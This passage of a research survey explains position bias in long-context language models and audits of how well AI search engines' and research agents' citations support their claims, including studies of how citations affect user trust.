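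Ma and colleagues later explained more exactly how training examples can teach a position bias. If the examples list distractors in search order, with the most convincing first, a promising passage near the start is more likely to be a distractor than an equally promising one near the end, so the best strategy is to trust early passages less. If the distractors are in random order and the answer is equally likely to be anywhere, position carries no information and an ideal learner ignores it. The team changed the training data in four ways, and each time the model's preference moved in the direction they had predicted.

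They turned this into a cheap treatment. They showed a model only the document with the answer and recorded its response, then trained a small add-on to give the same response when that document was shuffled among 19 distractors. For Vicuna-7B, an older open model, this took 2,287 examples and 51 minutes on one graphics processor. On 735 questions held back for the final test, its accuracy in percent was:

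| Position of the answer | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.0 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 58.0 |
| After training | 55.1 | 57.0 | 61.1 | 64.5 | 65.7 |

The dip disappeared, but a slope toward the end replaced it. The researchers traced this slope to how the model encodes distance between tokens, and could reduce it by changing that encoding.

Position effects are harder to fix when a question requires several documents. Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, found that models generally did better when the necessary documents were adjacent than when distractors separated them. There are 4,845 ways to choose positions for four documents among 20, far too many to cover one by one in training. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the differences. Summarizing the documents flattened the curves but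 in most cases reduced accuracy.

Benchmark designers also adopted Liu's methods. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used a version of the key-value test and placed answer passages at six evenly spaced positions in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Most of the 59 models tested had perfect scores on the popular "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model must find one fact planted in a long text, so that test could no longer distinguish them. As inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o's question-answering score, averaged over positions and datasets, fell only from 73.9 to 70.2, but its score for ranking passages by relevance fell from 86.9 to 50.0. Length alone can therefore sharply lower scores on a harder task, wherever the relevant text is.

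### Where the bias comes from

Part of the bias seems to exist before a model has learned anything. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, analyzed how strongly each input token can influence the output of an untrained decoder-only model. At that stage, each layer simply averages over the current token and those before it. The first token enters every average, and those averages enter the averages of the next layer, so its influence compounds. With $H$ layers and nothing else in the model, a token at fraction $x$ of the way through the input has influence

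$$\frac{(\ln(1/x))^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}$$

With one layer, a token's influence on the output is the same at every position. With more layers, influence rises steeply toward the start. The last token has a separate advantage because residual connections carry each token's own vector forward alongside the average, which gives the last token a direct route to the output. Tokens in the middle have neither this direct route nor the advantage of being near the start.

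Chowdhury measured the predicted U in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model and found that its broad shape remained after training. But this kind of influence differs from accuracy in finding a fact. The theory also can't be a complete explanation, since the smallest Llama-2 model had the same basic design but hardly favored the start.

Training tasks evidently matter too. In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Models that had to recall a whole list tended to begin with its first words, while those that had to recall only the last few words favored the end. When GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their recall became U-shaped, much like that of people who memorize lists. An encoder-decoder model trained to recall whole lists had no preference for the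 start, which fits Liu's result with Flan-UL2.

The same study linked the preference for the start to attention sinks, a pattern in which a model directs much of its attention to the first token even though that token carries little meaning. Disrupting the sinks removed the preference. However, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, found that sinks and position bias changed independently. Their four models had only about a million parameters each, so this is weak evidence about large models, but it suggests that removing attention sinks may not remove position bias.

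### Does the U-shape persist?

The "Lost in the Middle" pattern still appears in some models, but it is no longer a general rule. It depends on the model, the task, the length of the input and the text around the answer.

In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), Veseli, Chibane and colleagues offered one reason why attempts to reproduce the effect had produced conflicting results. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and measured each input's length as a share of the model's window. The U-shaped pattern appeared when the input filled up to about half of the window. Beyond that, the advantage of information at the start faded, and models did better the nearer the information was to the end.

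GPT-3.5-Turbo does not fit this account well. Twenty documents filled roughly 70% of its shorter window and less than a fifth of its longer one, yet both versions strongly favored the start. The shorter window may have been only a limit that OpenAI set on the service, in which case the comparison is only weak evidence against the account.

Newer commercial models differ sharply in how much a fact's position affects their accuracy. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) planted invented facts at ten depths in Balzac's fiction and tested four models up to their maximum context lengths. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a window of a million tokens, and DeepSeek-V3.2, with 128,000, extracted the facts almost perfectly at every depth. GPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% at the midpoint. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy followed a clear U-shaped curve, and on questions that required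 an inference it fell to nearly 50% in the middle.

Exact lookups remain easier, as they were for Claude-1.3. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports no drop in performance in the middle when a newer Claude model looked up drug data with unique identifiers, even with 97.5% of its context window full. Position affects other tasks differently. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, models did worst in the middle on tasks about words and paragraphs, but most did best there when filling in a missing sentence. In *BERAG* (2026), a study of questions about images, Qwen3-VL was stronger than its predecessor but still strongly favored the first four of 20 documents.

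The surrounding text can matter as much as position. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school math problem at the end or in the middle of a long input and asked nine models to solve it. The rest of the input consisted of other math problems, with or without solutions, or of unrelated prose. For the four newest models, accuracy with the problem at the end and in the middle was:

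| Model | Among solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Among unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% → 68% | 100% → 44% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% → 98% | 100% → 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 96% | 100% → 68% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% → 96% | 98% → 78% |

Three of the four newer models did well when the target problem was surrounded by solved problems, and the fourth improved greatly on an older model in its family, whose accuracy had fallen from 96% to 8%. All four did much worse when the surrounding problems were unsolved, but they may have failed to identify which problem to answer. When the target was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. When the team added a second copy of the target problem at the end, all nine models recovered at 8,000 tokens. The experiment had only 50 problems per condition.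 It also never put the target at the start, so it can show a drop in the middle but not a full U-shaped curve.

None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026, and developers' own reports may not provide the missing results. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven families of long-context benchmarks in the main results tables for the same four newer models and found none. The tables led with coding and agent tasks, which don't measure whether a model meets the standard that Liu and his coauthors proposed.

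## A human audit of citations in AI search engines

Citations in a generative search engine's answer help readers only if they support the text. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested whether they do in four commercial products: Microsoft's Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. People had to open the cited pages and compare them with each sentence, whereas in the "Lost in the Middle" experiments a program could score an output by searching it for the right answer.

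### Citation recall and precision

The study measured verifiability, a term borrowed from Wikipedia's rules for editors. An answer is fully verifiable if its citations support every statement and every citation supports the statement it is attached to. Each half of the definition has its own measure:

- Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement.

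A system needs both high recall and high precision. It could get high recall by citing every page on the internet after every sentence, but its precision would be very low. If it cited a source for only one sentence, which the source clearly supported, it could have perfect precision but low recall.

For simplicity, Liu and his coauthors treated each sentence as one statement and counted only the citations inside it. The annotators asked whether a reader would agree that "according to the cited pages" the sentence was true. They also judged whether each citation gave full, partial or no support. Precision is then

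$$\frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of citations in the answer, $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their sentence, and $T_{ps}$ is the number of partly supporting citations that earn credit. A partly supporting citation earns credit only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. For example, a sentence might say that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cite one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but both citations count.

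In one of the paper's examples, an answer has three statements. The first has two citations that each support part of it and together support all of it. The second has one citation, which does not support it, and the third has none. Only the first statement is fully supported, so recall is 1/3. Two of the three citations help support their statement, so precision is 2/3.

Liu and colleagues held that every statement about the outside world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempted only things like a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. This standard is strict because leaving a well-known fact uncited lowers recall as much as leaving a made-up claim uncited.

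### How the audit worked

The team put 1,450 queries to each system in February and March 2023 and saved the first complete response. The queries came from 12 sources. Seven were sets of real Google queries of different kinds, such as those with a short factual answer or an answer in a table. The others included essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford, debate topics written by a language model, and keywords based on how-to articles.

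Two more sets of questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One set contained old questions, which a search engine could answer by finding the original thread. The other contained new questions, which the team submitted as soon as they appeared, before search engines could index any replies.

The researchers recruited 34 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge the answers. To qualify, they had to study written guidelines and evaluate five sample responses, and the researchers gave them personal feedback on those evaluations. For each answer, they first rated its fluency and usefulness without seeing the citations, then checked how well the citations supported each sentence.

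One person judged most responses, but three people judged each response in a random sample of 250. Pairs of annotators agreed 82.0% of the time on how well a citation supported its sentence and 82.2% of the time on whether a sentence had full support. That is good agreement for a task with many borderline cases, though the figures are not corrected for chance agreement.

### Results

The results, with recall and precision in percent, were:

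| System | Recall | Precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5 | 74.5 | 4.50 |

The study's best-known number, the average recall, describes none of the four products well because YouChat, which often gave no citations, lowers it sharply. The other three averaged 65.0%, so about a third of their sentences lacked full support, compared with about half across all four. NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the queries, while the others answered nearly all.

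Recall varied with the type of question, averaging 63.4% on Google queries with short factual answers and 44.3% on the All Souls essay questions. The team suspected that when a search found no page that directly answered the question, the systems added statements that had no source.

Liu and colleagues called the results "unacceptably low" for products that already had millions of users. Even with YouChat excluded, that judgment seems fair for systems that presented citations as a reason to trust them. But some press coverage overstated the finding. The subtitle of Stanford HAI's own article said that half of the *responses* lacked supporting citations, when the study had counted statements.

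### Were the most useful answers the least reliable?

Systems with higher citation precision received lower usefulness ratings, with a correlation of -0.96. The paper attributes this to copying, since a sentence copied from a web page is almost always supported by that page but may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat cited its sources accurately but copied passages about biological evolution that were largely irrelevant.

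To test this explanation, the team measured how closely each system's sentences matched the supporting passages that annotators had found. Bing Chat had the closest match and the highest precision, and the correlation between similarity and precision across the four systems was 0.80. Perplexity.ai fits the explanation poorly, since it copied the least of the four but had the second-highest precision.

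In his interview with Stanford HAI, Liu called an answer stitched together from different pages a "Franken-response" that was clumsy but well supported. He warned people to be most wary of the statements that seem most persuasive.

The evidence for such a general warning is weak. The correlation of -0.96 is based on only four points, one average per system, and the usefulness ratings differed by only 0.28 on a five-point scale. The systems also differed in their models, search tools and design, any of which might have affected both scores. Across the 12 query sources, precision and usefulness tended to rise together. Both were lowest on the All Souls questions (67.8% and 4.38) and high on Google queries with a short answer inside a paragraph (81.5% and 4.62). Easier questions probably improve both scores, so this pattern doesn't refute the copying explanation, but it does show that useful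 answers don't always have bad citations.

### What the audit did not measure

Verifiability differs from truth, since a sentence can faithfully repeat a false web page, or be true but have no citation. The authors chose verifiability partly because annotators can judge it more easily, but they noted that accuracy also matters because readers may never open the sources. Other tests measure truth more directly. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims in the news and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

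The paper also acknowledges that a sentence may contain several claims. If its citations support only four out of five, the whole sentence counts as unsupported. When one citation follows two sentences, it is often unclear whether it covers both. The audit counted it only for the sentence it appeared in, which may have made recall somewhat lower than a more generous reading would.

### Later audits

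The audits of 2025 and 2026 mostly replaced human annotators with language models. They also defined support differently, which affects the results so much that the percentages can't be read as a trend.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) studied the summaries that Google places above its search results. It split each summary into single facts, which avoids the problem of sentences with several claims, and checked each fact against all the pages the summary cited. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine search and research products in a similar way. It counted a statement as supported if any listed source backed it, even if the answer cited that source elsewhere or not at all. A correct statement with a citation to the wrong page could pass both tests but would fail Liu's.

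Two other teams studied deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked each cited claim against its page, much like Liu's precision measure. But it counted a citation at the end of a passage as also covering the uncited sentences before it, and it gave no special credit to sources that support a sentence only in combination. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used the measure closest to Liu's recall, checking whether each sentence needed a citation and, if so, whether its citations supported it.

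| Audit | Judge | Support had to come from | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | People | The sentence's own citations | 11.1–68.7% of sentences |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Language model | Any listed source | 2.5–87.5% of relevant statements |
| Xu and colleagues | Language model | Any page cited in the summary | 89.0% of claims |
| Onweller and colleagues | Language model | The particular page cited | 39–77% of cited claims, leading models |
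| Hirsch and colleagues | Language model | The sentence's own citations | 7.1–58.7% of sentences |

Google's summaries did well by the looser standard, and the true share of supported claims may be higher than 89%, because Xu and colleagues could not read cited pages on social media and weather forecasts had often changed by the time they fetched the page. If the unread social media pages had supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the unsupported share would have fallen from 11.0% to about 5.3%. However, a cited page directly contradicted 2.7% of the claims. A source's credibility had almost no correlation with whether the summary represented it faithfully.

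The lowest figure in the table is harder to believe. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues reported that 97.5% of the relevant statements from Perplexity's research agent had no support in any listed source. They also reported that 58.0% of its citations were accurate, meaning that the cited statements did have support. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant. The judge's decisions on support correlated with human decisions at only 0.62. For OpenAI's GPT-5 research agent, 12.5% of relevant statements were unsupported.

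Working links were a poor guide to whether research agents' citations were accurate. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, at least 94% of the leading models' links worked, and most led to a page on the right subject. But as the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's citation accuracy fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers attributed the declines to information overload but did not test the cause. Their explanation would fit Liu's earlier finding that models make poor use of many retrieved documents.

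Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors through systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. In AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the main agent, which assembles the report. Most of these were problems with citations rather than invented facts. Telling that agent not to use information without a citation raised recall from 64.5% to 69.6% and precision from 87.6% to 91.0% on 50 queries, with no loss of quality. The weakest system, which ran on a much smaller model, more often attached a made-up statistic to a real source.

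Even audits of the same kind of product disagree widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best research agent scored 65% for citation quality. None of these later audits had people judge newer systems' answers to Liu's questions, so it is unclear how much citations have improved since 2023.

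### Do citations earn trust they don't deserve?

Citations are meant to help people check an answer, but they may also reassure people who never check it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Participants read answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some saw Google's AI-generated answers with links to sources, and others saw the same text without links.

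The links raised trust equally whether they were all valid or included a broken, irrelevant or invented one. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree. Links also led participants to click more and spend longer on the answers.

The bad links were easy to miss, though, because Li and Aral altered only one reference per answer in seven of the nine tasks. In the other two, Google's original answer already contained an invented reference, so everyone who saw links saw the same flawed ones. The experiment therefore shows that people overlook an occasional bad citation, but not that they would accept a list of only bad ones.

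In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some of which were random. Even random citations raised trust. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because of what they found. But participants chose whether to check, and those who did may have been more suspicious from the start.
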